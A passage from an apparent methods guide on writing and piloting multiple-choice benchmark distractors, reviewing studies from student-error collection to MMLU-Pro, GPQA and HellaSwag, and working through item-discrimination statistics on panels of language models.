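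Both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed. A worker can now paste the stem into a chatbot, and the reply will look like a sincere attempt by a well-informed person. Filtering out blanks and song lyrics won't catch these replies, so supervised respondents are safer. Otherwise, a builder testing AI models may be collecting the models' own mistakes.

### Replacing unused distractors in a medical exam

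Ali and colleagues avoided most of these problems by collecting errors from the students the test was for. Five days before their real exam, first-year medical students came to an optional practice session. About half, chosen at random, received the questions as free-response items, and the rest received multiple-choice items. After four years, the team replaced 31 of the distractors that nobody had chosen with common wrong answers from the free-response papers and deleted the other five. The next two classes took the revised test.

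These students had just taken the course, so they were not strictly naive. That is an advantage here, because they made these errors even after being taught.

Ali and colleagues judged the distractors by estimating how many students would get each item right if those who couldn't answer it as a free response guessed evenly among the options. If 60% of students answer an item correctly in that format, the expected score with five options is 68%. A score well above that suggests weak distractors.

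| Class | Version | Students | Expected share correct | Actual share correct | Distractors per item chosen by at least 5% | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 31 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Original | 31 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Original | 23 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 4 | Original | 27 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 5 | Revised | 71 | – | 0.74 | 1.65 | 0.74 |
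| 6 | Revised | 33 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

(Everyone in class 5 took the multiple-choice version, so it has no expected score.)

The gap between expected and actual scores fell from 7 or 8 percentage points to 3. Ali and colleagues report this gap as Cohen's d, here the gap divided by how much difficulty varies between items, which fell from 0.40–0.59 to 0.15. The published expected scores are slightly higher than the formula gives, as if the team had divided by the number of distractors instead of the number of options. Using the formula as described, the gap would be about 8 to 10 points before and 4 after, so it would still fall by roughly half.

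However, the "after" figure comes from only one class. A rough calculation from the published spreads of scores gives each class's gap a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 4 or 5 points could well be due to chance.

The revised test's reliability looks good, at 0.74 and 0.78, but the highest figure in the table, 0.80, came from a class that took the original test. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a few unusually weak students in class 1, where the lowest score was 8 out of 23, compared with 12 to 14 in the next three classes. Weak students widen the range of scores, which raises reliability. But the lowest scores in classes 5 and 6 were 7 and 9, so the same explanation could account for their results too. However, the students in class 6 who took the free-response version had an ordinary spread of scores. This is some evidence for the new distractors, because it suggests that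 the class was not unusually mixed.

Average discrimination, measured as a correlation with total scores, follows the same pattern. It was 0.43 in class 1, between 0.25 and 0.30 in the next three classes, and 0.38 and 0.39 with the revised test.

The number of distractors that students used is the most direct measure, but it gives the least support. It rose to 1.65 per item in class 5 but was only 1.00 in class 6, within the original test's range of 0.87 to 1.04. Class 5 also got more answers wrong than any other class, which by itself pushes more distractors over the 5% threshold for counting as used. The count is also noisy, because two students in a class of 33 are enough to put a distractor over that threshold. It also doesn't measure whether weaker students were the ones choosing each distractor, which is half of the usual definition of a functioning distractor.

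The larger problem is that Ali and colleagues compared the new distractors with options that nobody had ever chosen, and almost any substitute would do at least as well as those. They did not give any students a fresh set of distractors written by teaching staff who knew the first set had failed. The results are therefore reasonable evidence for replacing unused distractors, but they don't show that free responses are the best source of new ones.

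### Sorting thousands of answers

Reading a hundred answers per question is hard when a benchmark has thousands of questions, as some may. Language-learning software already collects wrong answers on that scale. *Generating Competitive Distractors from Student Error Data* (Braam, van der Velde and van Rijn) describes a program that started with over 12 million responses typed by Dutch secondary-school pupils practising German vocabulary. The program kept wrong answers whose spelling was at least 70% similar to the correct one, and removed any containing a three-letter sequence unknown in German, since those were probably typing slips. It ranked the remaining plausible errors, more than 117,000 of them, by frequency and picked two distractors for each of 2,059 words. Only 2.38% of the 4,118 distractors came from a backup routine that invents misspellings.

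The filter suits a test of spelling but not a test of meaning, because it discards the answers of pupils who confused one German word with a quite different one. Braam and colleagues had not yet tested the distractors on learners, and they did not know whether errors collected from one population would work for another. In their example, a French speaker may misspell the English word "league" because of the French "ligue", an influence that a German speaker would not have.

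Answers in full sentences are harder to sort. Shin and colleagues analyzed 1,515 answers by tenth-grade students to a biology question about processes that cells use. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. They identified 22 misconceptions this way and used them to write distractors.

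A person still has to read the groups and decide what each one means, and answers that share words don't always share a belief. The method ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "water moves from the cell into the salt solution" from "water moves from the salt solution into the cell". In a biology test, one of those could be the correct answer and the other the distractor.

Shimmei, Uto and colleagues (2026) present AnaQuest in *Misconception-Aware Prompting Can Generate Authentic Analytical Multiple-Choice Questions*. In this prompting technique, a language model reads students' answers to open questions, identifies common errors and writes true and false statements to use as options. They put the statements into real exams and used item response theory to estimate each one's difficulty and discrimination. On both measures, AnaQuest's statements were closer to certified human-written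 ones than statements ChatGPT wrote without access to the students' errors.

That is useful evidence that real errors improve what a model writes, and it comes from exam results rather than expert ratings. But the comparison used human-written statements as the standard, so it can't show that collected errors produce better distractors than human writers do.

### Collected errors compared with other distractors

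A fair comparison would keep the stems the same, vary only the source of the distractors, and give each version to similar test-takers. *Distractor Method Study* (Riegel, 1950) did something close to this with mathematics items on the SAT, the US college admissions test. It compared items whose distractors came from wrong methods of solving the problem, items whose distractors were arbitrary, and items that mixed the two. The experiment used twelve trial sections of 20 items each and compared results with students' scores on the regular mathematics section.

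Items with arbitrary distractors were easier but just as reliable. The average total score and the spread of scores did not change significantly. Riegel concluded that the test could use only arbitrary distractors.

The items got easier because students who solve an equation wrongly and don't find their result among the options know they have made a mistake and can try again, whereas they would have chosen that result if it had been listed. Surprisingly, including these wrong results as options did not improve reliability. Perhaps able students make careless mistakes too, and error-based distractors penalise them along with the weak ones.

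The result is a limited guide to benchmarks. In mathematics, a test-taker can usually work out the answer and then look for it among the options, but in a question about the seasons they may have only the options to go on. Riegel's wrong methods were also not necessarily the ones students used most. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that distractors based on real errors rank test-takers better just because they lower scores.

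Wrong answers collected from students might be expected to do better at explaining errors, which is what concept inventories use them for. Birenbaum and Tatsuoka checked this in *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats* with a 38-item test on adding fractions. They gave it in free-response form to 148 eighth-graders and in multiple-choice form to 137 others from the same school. Each multiple-choice item had five distractors, chosen by counting the errors students made in a pilot.

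The two groups had similar average scores, and both versions were extremely reliable (0.98 and 0.97). Birenbaum and Tatsuoka then tried to match each student's whole pattern of right and wrong answers to a consistent faulty method, such as one that works only for fractions with the same denominator. In the free-response group, 84.5% of the patterns matched a faulty method that made sense, compared with fewer than two-thirds in the multiple-choice group. The multiple-choice group also made a wider variety of errors, even though its options represented only 20 kinds of error and the analysis of the free responses recognised 69.

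Birenbaum and Tatsuoka suggest that students looked for hints in the options and judged which one seemed right, instead of carrying out the whole calculation. Because every distractor was a common mistake, students who hadn't mastered the method had several tempting answers to choose from and became less consistent. The groups came from two consecutive years rather than a random split, but their scores were similar, so a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation.

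Even distractors taken directly from students' errors lost some of the information in the original answers. Test builders who want to explain mistakes should keep the free responses and analyse them with the multiple-choice results, especially if test-takers are likely to work backwards from the options.

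## Wrong answers from experts, exams and models

The best-known AI benchmarks copied their wrong answers from exams, had experts or a language model write them, or generated far more options than they needed and kept the ones that fooled a chosen model. They did not collect wrong answers from people who had tried the questions.

### Existing exams

Copying existing questions takes the least work, because the wrong answers come with them. University students gathered 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects from free websites for MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Some were practice questions for tests such as the US medical licensing exam.

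The best such questions draw on a teacher's knowledge of how students go wrong. In one, students must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The answer is 76, and one distractor is 75, which students get by subtracting 25 from 100 and forgetting that the list includes both ends. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to judge the items in twelve benchmarks. The models found implausible distractors in 11% of items from student exams and 56% of the rest.

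A question that was free online may also be in a model's training data, along with its answer. A builder who copies an exam gets no record of how many students chose each distractor. Nearly half of the distractors in the university exams described earlier were flawed, and without that record the builder can't tell which ones.

Some builders make a test harder by selecting the harder exam questions. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) presents ARC, a set of 7,787 grade-school science questions. A question went into ARC's Challenge Set only if two simple programs both got it wrong. One looked up relevant text, and the other used how often words occur together. The questions kept the exam writers' original distractors.

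This kind of selection tends to keep questions with a wrong key, because a program that answers one correctly is marked wrong, which makes the question look hard. MMLU-Pro used a similar filter with eight small models and discarded 42% of MMLU's questions as too easy. If 3% of the original questions had a wrong key and all of those survived, their share would rise to about 5%.

Ready-made options may not be much of an advantage. *SuperGPQA* (2025), which presents a benchmark covering 285 graduate disciplines, reports that multiple-choice questions adapted from calculation and reasoning problems usually discriminated better than multiple-choice questions found online. The adapted problems may have been better questions to begin with, so this is weak evidence about the distractors.

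### Subject experts

GPQA, the source of the Diamond set described earlier, used a more expensive method. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they identified afterwards. Skilled non-experts got 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question on average with unrestricted access to the web. A question entered the Diamond set only if both expert checkers got it right and most non-experts got it wrong.

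The expert check can expose a wrong key or a badly worded question. The non-expert check removes questions that people can answer by searching the web or ruling out options. By the formula from the section on aims, someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest would score 34%, so the distractors were evidently hard to rule out.

A question can pass the non-expert check even if nobody believes its distractors. If three people guess blindly among four options, at least two of them will be wrong 84% of the time. This matters little for a leaderboard, but a test builder who wants to explain errors would need to know which options the non-experts chose and why.

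Experts also make mistakes. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a new group of experts rechecked the Diamond set. The researchers marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, one of the original checkers had already expressed doubt. The best models miss only about eight questions in the set, so seven unreliable ones are a lot.

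*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a related warning sign in six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. Weaker models seemed to answer them almost at random, while stronger models chose the same distractor. Only a specialist can tell whether that distractor is a convincing wrong answer or the correct one.

### Options written by a language model

Specialists are scarce, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had a model write most of the distractors in *MMLU-Pro*. They kept the harder MMLU questions and added others from a science website and two collections of problems. The additions make up 43% of the final 12,032 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote three distractors for problems that had none, and then expanded questions from four options to ten. The prompt included one worked example, about the UN Security Council, in which the new options mostly reshuffle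 the old ones. One gives the veto to the ten rotating members instead of the five permanent ones.

Experts checked the answer keys. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then searched for distractors that might be correct, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. They recorded over 2,200 cases and removed those options, which left 83% of the questions with ten options and an average of 9.47 options per question.

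In one question, for example, the test-taker must find the magnification of a telescope whose two lenses are 100 cm apart and whose eyepiece has a focal length of 20 cm. The other lens must have a focal length of 80 cm, so the answer is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. A hurried student might well divide 100 by 20 and choose the distractor 5. It is harder to think of a mistake that leads to 15, 30 or 50, which are also options.

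A long list of numbers can also make errors harder to interpret. In a question about a lens in water, OpenAI's GPT-4o calculated a focal length of 26.5 inches, didn't find it among the options and picked the nearest, 25.2, while the answer key gave 35.2. The response data would show that the model chose 25.2 but not that it had calculated 26.5.

### Why a lower score doesn't prove that an item is better

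GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro when both tests were current. The new distractors could have lowered the score either by catching a model that had been guessing or by being faulty.

In one MMLU-Pro question, the test-taker has to give the change in an element's atomic number after it emits some particles. The key is "zero", but one of the model-written distractors is "does not change", so a model that solves the problem still has to choose between two equivalent answers. Balepur and colleagues' judges predicted that such faults are more common in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation from their figures, which assumes that each distractor is faulty independently of the others.

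| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors per item | 3 | about 8.5 |
| Items with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Items with a "wrong" option that is correct | 10% | 22% |
| Implausible, per distractor | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Correct, per distractor | 3.5% | 2.9% |

If a model knew every answer but picked at random when a question had two correct options, it would score about 95% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU-Pro. The best published scores on MMLU-Pro are just under 90%, though this may be a coincidence. The fault rates behind these estimates are predictions by AI judges rather than expert counts, and a model can often guess which answer the question writer intended.

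Judged per distractor, GPT-4 Turbo's options appear to have been no worse than the exam writers', at least after experts had removed many of the bad ones. The items got worse mainly because each had more distractors that could turn out to be correct, and one correct distractor is enough to spoil an item.

Scores also fall because a guess is less likely to be right with ten options than with four, so a wider gap between models is better evidence that the test has improved than a lower average is. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU and by 8.9 on MMLU-Pro. Going from four options to ten should widen a gap by only about a fifth if models guess evenly among the options. The rest of the increase must have other causes, probably the harder questions.

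To judge the distractors alone, a researcher has to keep the questions fixed. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained a version of Meta's Llama to write distractors and used it to replace all three in every MMLU question. They tested 21 models on the original and modified versions. Accuracy was about five points lower on average on the modified version, but the models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order).

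This is the best argument for model-written distractors when the builder only wants to rank models. But the models ranged from chance level to about 80% correct, and almost any sensible test would put models that far apart in roughly the same order. The evidence would be stronger if the method preserved the order of ten models with similar scores.

The system also had trouble when the key was "all of these". The other options must then all be true, but the model had been trained to write false options and sometimes did so, which made the key wrong.

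In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) found that distractors, whether written by models or humans, are often things that people write about less than the correct answer. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, someone who hasn't seen the question should guess Paris. In their science questions, always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia beat random guessing by up to nine points.

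### Asking models to imitate students

A model might write better distractors if it worked out how students go wrong. A student who forgets to flip the second fraction when dividing will calculate 1/3 ÷ 1/2 as 1/6 instead of 2/3, so 1/6 is a sensible distractor. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 for three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics questions and checked how many matched those written by experts. Without reasoning, 34% of DeepSeek-V3.2's distractors and 42% of GLM-4.7's matched. With reasoning, both models reached 52%.

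The models usually solved the problem first, then went back to a particular step and made a mistake there, much as guides for human writers recommend. They were also good at making specific mistakes on request. When the researchers described a particular student error to DeepSeek, its answer matched the description 92% of the time.

The failures came more often from solving the original problem incorrectly or from discarding good candidates at the end. Giving DeepSeek the correct answer raised the match from 52% to 56%. A test builder who uses a model this way should therefore give it the correct answer and review the rejected candidates as well as the final three.

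A distractor that matches an expert's may still not attract any students, though. Even when DeepSeek was imitating a known error, its answer agreed with the experts' distractor for that error in only 62% of cases, because one faulty belief can lead to several wrong answers. Some of the distractors that didn't match may therefore have been good ones.

In *Brains vs. Algorithms?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared course developers' distractors with ChatGPT's for five questions from an online high-school course on AI. Four experts, who didn't know who had written which distractors, gave 28 votes to the developers' and 22 to ChatGPT's. The 80 students tested also tended to choose the developers' distractors more often on their first attempt.

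Experts again misjudged what attracts learners in a question about what the variable "Cbest" represents in a formula for judging restaurant reviews. The correct answer was the number of times the word "best" appears. The experts' favourite distractor, which ChatGPT wrote, was the review's overall sentiment score, but no student chose it on the first attempt.

A distractor's popularity can also be misleading. In a question about which exact phrases a program would find in a review, 60% of students chose the developers' distractor "top notch", but the review contained "top-notch", so they may only have overlooked the hyphen. The most popular distractor, chosen by 72%, is counted as the developers' in the results, although ChatGPT had written the same one.

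Five questions are too few to tell whether people or models write better distractors. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zengaffinen and colleagues included wrong answers gathered from students' free responses, so we can't tell from their results whether such answers would have been better than both the human-written and the model-written distractors.

### Adversarial filtering

Another approach, adversarial filtering, is to generate many wrong answers and keep those that a chosen model fails to recognise as wrong. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used it to build *HellaSwag*, a test of common sense in which the test-taker picks the most likely continuation of a short passage from video captions or a how-to article.

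1. Take a passage and its real continuation, which is the key.
2. Have a language model write many false continuations.
3. Train a second model on part of the data to tell real continuations from false ones.
4. In the rest of the data, replace the false continuations that the second model spots easily.
5. Divide the data differently and repeat until the second model's accuracy stops falling.
6. Have people check the survivors, and replace any false continuation that they find realistic.

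For HellaSwag's predecessor, the builders started with 1,023 false endings per question and filtered them down to nine, according to *SWAG* (2018). HellaSwag has 70,000 questions. In one about driving, a false ending is that drivers should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. In 2019, people scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, while BERT, a Google language model that was also used to filter the false endings, scored 47.3%.

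At its best, the method finds wrong answers with little effort that are obvious to people and difficult for machines. But the difficulty depends heavily on which models filter the answers. SWAG filtered its endings against models simpler than BERT, and BERT soon scored about 87%. It still scored 75% when Zellers and colleagues removed the passages, so much of its success came from recognising machine-written endings. HellaSwag used better generators and filters, but when the team filtered its how-to questions with a smaller version of BERT, the larger version scored 63%.

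More seriously, an option may pass the filter because it is a good answer. Before the human checks, people picked the real ending in only 60% of the caption questions. Several rounds of replacement raised this to 94%. Even so, the AI judges in *BenchMarker* predicted that 18% of HellaSwag's items have more than one correct answer.

The human check was affordable because anyone can see that stopping for only two seconds at a red light is bad advice. In graduate chemistry, only a chemist could check the options, and the method would lose much of its cost advantage. The surviving distractors also reveal little about why a model erred, because the filter keeps options that fool a model regardless of what belief, if any, they reflect.

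### How many options to write

Educational testers tend to recommend fewer options than benchmark builders use. Rodriguez's 2005 review of 80 years of research favoured three options per item. With three options, writers don't have to find a third distractor, and students can answer more items in the same time.

Models don't get tired, so saving time matters less for them, and the case for ten options rests mainly on guessing. Suppose a test has *n* items with *m* options each. A model knows a share *K* of the answers, guesses evenly on the rest, and gets the usual correction for guessing. Luck then leaves a standard error in the estimate of *K* equal to

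√((1 − K) / (n × (m − 1))).

The term n × (m − 1) is the total number of distractors in the test. Increasing the distractors per item from three to nine therefore reduces the noise from guessing exactly as much as tripling the number of items. The table applies the formula to a model that knows half the answers on a 198-item test. The last column assumes that 3% of distractors are in fact correct, close to the rates estimated above.

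| Options | Expected score | Standard error from guessing | Items with a correct "distractor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 3.6 points | 6% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 2.9 points | 9% |
| 5 | 60% | 2.5 points | 11% |
| 10 | 55% | 1.7 points | 24% |

A builder who can write more questions should usually do so, with two or three good distractors for each. This reduces the noise from guessing, just as longer lists of options would, and the test also covers more of the subject and fewer items are spoiled. Ten options make sense when questions are scarce and each distractor is easy to check, as with numerical answers. MMLU-Pro had little need for ten options to reduce guessing noise, because with 12,000 questions the standard error would be about 0.4 points with four options and 0.2 with ten.

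The formula also assumes that every distractor is equally attractive to a model that is guessing. Weak distractors make an item longer without reducing lucky guesses. This is a reason to be wary of simply adding options until scores fall, as *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) does in its extension of MMLU-Pro.

Test designers can also make a test harder without writing any distractors. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above". In a four-option question, this removes the right answer a quarter of the time, making "None of the above" correct. They left a question unchanged if it asked for the best of several defensible answers, because removing the best one would make the second-best correct. About a fifth of MMLU's questions are like this.

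Across several benchmarks, 18 open-weight models lost 12 points on average, with individual losses from 7 to 20. The ranking also changed, and a small Qwen2.5 model went from 2 points behind the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on the original questions to 12 points behind on the new ones. On MMLU and related tests, models still lost about five points on average when they reasoned before answering.

With "None of the above" as an option, GPT-4o could have rejected all the listed focal lengths in the lens question instead of choosing the nearest. But if that option had replaced the key, GPT-4o would have got the mark despite its wrong calculation. Elhady and colleagues also cite research in which people avoided "None of the above" even when it was correct, and a model that did the same would lose marks on questions it could otherwise answer. The substitution is a useful extra check on whether a model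 depends on seeing the right answer among the options, but it is a poor replacement for a good distractor, because a wrong choice of "None of the above" doesn't show what answer the model reached.

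## Piloting items on a panel of models

A pilot is a trial run of draft items. It shows how many test-takers choose each option and whether those test-takers are strong or weak, so the builder can repair bad items before anyone relies on the scores. Psychologists usually pilot items on about 50 to 300 people, as Forthmann, Förster and colleagues (2020) note in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?* A benchmark builder may struggle to find 50 models that differ meaningfully.

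### Choosing the panel

The panel needs models that make mistakes. *EduArt* (2026) tested models on 871 art-history items and found 40 that every model answered correctly, so discrimination could not be calculated for those items. As in Sadler's astronomy study, the panel also needs some test-takers that have overcome the misconceptions in the distractors. A sensible panel therefore ranges from models that miss most of the items to the best available, with many near the level at which the finished test has to distinguish between models.

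Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, recommend a panel of 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, with new models added every quarter. When they tested panels on a set of school mathematics problems, their statistics identified faulty questions more accurately as the number and variety of models grew.

If the builder keeps items because certain models got them wrong, those models start the finished test at a disadvantage, and related models may too. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, chose items that tricked a panel of five models from different companies. In a later analysis, models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did noticeably better on items that had qualified without the help of their own company's model than on the full set. It is safer to leave the panel models out of the final ranking, or at least to name them.

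### Shuffling, repeating and reasoning

Language models often favour an option because of its position or letter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options. They suspect that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. Yet in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options changed the average accuracy of two models by less than one percentage point.

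A small change in the average score can hide a large position bias. A model that picks the first option whenever it is unsure gains marks when the key comes first and loses them when it doesn't, so its average may barely change. But its wrong answers all go to whichever distractor comes first. If many models share this bias and see the options in the same order, a weak distractor will appear effective because it is listed first.

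The simplest protection against position bias is to shuffle the options separately for each model and record the text of the chosen option instead of its letter. With four options, a more thorough method is to run every item in four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), so that each option appears once in each position. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering is the only workable remedy when testers reach a model through a company's servers and receive only text. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias. Options such as "both A and B" need rewriting before shuffling.

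The four rotations also give four answers per model. A model that guessed blindly each time would choose the same wrong option in all four runs about 1% of the time, so a consistent wrong choice suggests a stable belief, or at least a stable preference, while scattered choices suggest guessing. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the US law-school admission test, uses five runs per question and reports how often all five agree.

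Repeated runs of a model should be combined into one score per item, so a model that chooses the key in three runs out of four counts as one test-taker with a score of 0.75. Counting five runs each of 40 models as 200 test-takers would make the results look far more certain than they are, because a model that has learned something false will usually repeat the same wrong answer.

Builders should pilot with the reasoning setting that the finished test will use. Models may choose a distractor when they answer quickly but reject it when they work through the problem. Turning reasoning off is an easy way to get more errors from strong models, but they may differ from the errors those models make with reasoning on. Running one model both ways gives closely related results, so the panel should include only one of the two versions. Builders should count refusals and unreadable replies separately,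 since they don't show that any distractor worked.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Two simple statistics come first:

difficulty = models that choose the key ÷ all models

upper-lower index = (*U* − *L*) ÷ *n*

To calculate the discrimination index, the builder ranks the models by their scores on the other items and compares a high group with a low group of the same size. The index is (*U* − *L*)/*n*, where *U* and *L* are the numbers of models in the high and low groups that choose the correct answer, and *n* is the size of one group. It runs from −1 to 1. *Item Discrimination Indices*, a reference page on test statistics, describes the common practice of using the top and bottom 27% of test-takers, and gives 0.4 as a high value and anything under 0.2 as low. With 40 models, 27% is only 11 per group, so the invented example below uses the top and bottom halves.

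| Option | Item 1: upper 20 | Item 1: lower 20 | Item 2: upper 20 | Item 2: lower 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B (key) | 16 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In Item 1, 24 of the 40 models choose the key, so the difficulty is 0.60. The upper-lower index is (16 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.40. Distractors A and C attract more weak models than strong ones, as they should. No model chooses D, so it does not function as a distractor, and the item effectively has three options.

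Item 2 has a difficulty of 0.50 and an index of (12 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.20. Only weak models chose C or D. Fourteen models chose A, more of them strong than weak.

Item 2 has the more serious problem. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* compared the two kinds of faulty distractor in 973 four-option items. Items whose distractors hardly anyone chose still discriminated acceptably on average, but items with two or more distractors that did not attract weaker students more than stronger ones had almost no discrimination. This is partly arithmetic, since a strong student who chooses a distractor has not chosen the key.

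The upper-lower index ignores differences within each half. The point-biserial correlation uses every model's score:

*r* = (*M*<sub>key</sub> − *M*) ÷ *S* × √(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

*M*<sub>key</sub> is the average test score of the models that chose the key, *M* and *S* are the average and standard deviation for all models, and *p* is the item's difficulty, the share of models that chose the key. Suppose the 24 models that got Item 1 right average 62% on the test, while all 40 average 58% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The correlation is then 4 ÷ 12 × √(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Classroom testers usually look for a correlation of at least 0.20.

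The test score should leave out the item under study, because otherwise the item partly correlates with itself. ACER, an Australian educational research organisation, points out that this matters most for short tests. If 20 items had equal variance and were uncorrelated, each would still correlate at about 0.22 with the total, enough to pass the usual threshold. In a benchmark with thousands of items, the effect is negligible.

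### Why strong models might choose a wrong answer

Shuffling should already have ruled out the possibility that models chose A in Item 2 only because it came first. Three main explanations remain:

- The answer sheet is wrong, and A is the correct answer.
- A and B are both correct, perhaps because the stem is ambiguous.
- A reflects a misconception that strong models share.

*A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice Options* (Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek, 2020) describes the typical pattern for an item with a wrong key. In its example, 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers choose a "distractor", while the supposed key attracts mostly low scorers. In item 2, by contrast, strong models choose the key more often than weak models do. That makes a second correct answer or a shared misconception more likely, but a difficult question with a wrong key could produce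 the same counts.

The deciding check is to have subject experts answer the item without seeing the key or the models' choices, and then judge each option separately. If they choose A and reject B, the key is wrong. If they accept both, the item has two correct answers. If they choose B and can explain exactly what is wrong with A, then A is probably a misconception. The item may then be working well as a diagnostic, since misconceptions can become more common before they fade (see "Deciding what the wrong answers are for").

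The models' written reasoning can help experts find an ambiguity they would otherwise miss. But agreement among models can't settle which answer is correct, because strong models can make the same mistake.

### Attali and Fraenkel's objection

Many testers also calculate a point-biserial for each distractor, using the formula above with the average score of those who chose it and the share who did. A good distractor is supposed to have a negative value. In *The point-biserial as a discrimination index for distractors in multiple-choice items* (2000), Attali and Fraenkel argue that this is the wrong comparison and can lead testers to reject good items.

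They object that the ordinary statistic compares the people who chose a distractor with everyone else, including those who chose other distractors. On a hard item, most of the others may have been even further from the right answer. The distractor then gets a positive correlation even though the people who chose it are clearly weaker than those who answered correctly.

Attali and Fraenkel's alternative compares only the people who chose the distractor with those who chose the key:

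*r*<sub>DC</sub> = (*M*<sub>D</sub> − *M*<sub>DC</sub>) ÷ *S*<sub>DC</sub> × √(*P*<sub>D</sub> ÷ *P*<sub>C</sub>)

*M*<sub>D</sub> is the average score of those who chose the distractor. *M*<sub>DC</sub> and *S*<sub>DC</sub> are the average and standard deviation of the scores of everyone who chose the distractor or the key. *P*<sub>D</sub> is the share of all test-takers who chose the distractor, and *P*<sub>C</sub> is the share who chose the key.

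The table shows both formulas applied to distractor A in three items, with each model scored 1 if it is in the upper half and 0 if it is in the lower half. In the new, harder item, nine models from the upper half and one from the lower half choose the key, seven from the upper half and five from the lower half choose A, and two from the upper half and seven from the lower half choose each of the other distractors.

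| Item | Strong models among those choosing A | Strong models among those choosing the key | Ordinary correlation for A | Attali and Fraenkel's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 33% | 67% | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Item 2 | 57% | 60% | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Harder item | 58% | 90% | 0.11 | −0.35 |

In the harder of the last two items, the models that choose the key are much stronger than those that choose A, so A works as a wrong answer should. In Item 2 the two groups are almost equally strong, so A is suspicious by either measure. The ordinary statistic doesn't distinguish these cases, since it is equally bad for A in both items.

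The alternative correlation needs its own thresholds. In Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek's data, it averaged 0.16 lower than the ordinary correlation, so they suggest that a good distractor should score below −0.15, not just below zero.

### Other distractor statistics

Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek tried several ways of screening 910 three-option items for an English test, with over 400 students answering each item. The strictest was a chi-square test, which checks whether a distractor's popularity differs across five groups of students, from weakest to strongest. It was the only reason for rejecting 248 of the items. One distractor failed despite a reasonable decline in the number of students choosing it, from 26 in the weakest group through 24, 22 and 16 to 14 in the strongest.

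The researchers dropped the chi-square test because they considered it too strict. It also ignores the order of the groups, which is a worse flaw for this purpose, because a distractor that steadily gains popularity among stronger students gets the same result as one that steadily loses it.

They also compared the average scores of students who chose each option, which gave nearly the same results as Attali and Fraenkel's correlation. One method rejected 139 items and the other 133, and both rejected 129 of the same items, so a builder needs only one of the two. Two simple counts caught other problems. Each distractor should attract at least 10% of low scorers and fewer than a third of high scorers. Distractor A in Item 2 fails the second rule because 40% of the strong models choose it.

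None of these statistics shows whether test-takers who choose different distractors differ in ability. To measure this, Forthmann and colleagues propose a canonical correlation between choice of distractor and test score, calculated only for the test-takers who got the item wrong. In their simulations, with 100 to 500 test-takers, 0.30 was a reasonable threshold for distractors worth modelling in detail.

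With the same upper-half and lower-half scoring as before, the value is about 0.22 for Item 1 and 0.53 for Item 2. Item 2's value is higher because choosing C or D indicates that a model is weak, while choosing A does not. So an item can discriminate poorly when scored right or wrong and still have informative distractors. But Item 2 has only 20 errors, and with so few errors and three distractors, chance alone would typically produce a value of about 0.3. The option curves in "Modelling each wrong answer with item response theory" use the same information more fully but need even more data.

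### What 40 models cannot decide

The table shows the 95% confidence interval around a point-biserial of 0.30, using the standard approximation for correlations and assuming that the models are independent.

| Independent models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 40 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.09 to 0.49 |
| 120 | 0.13 to 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

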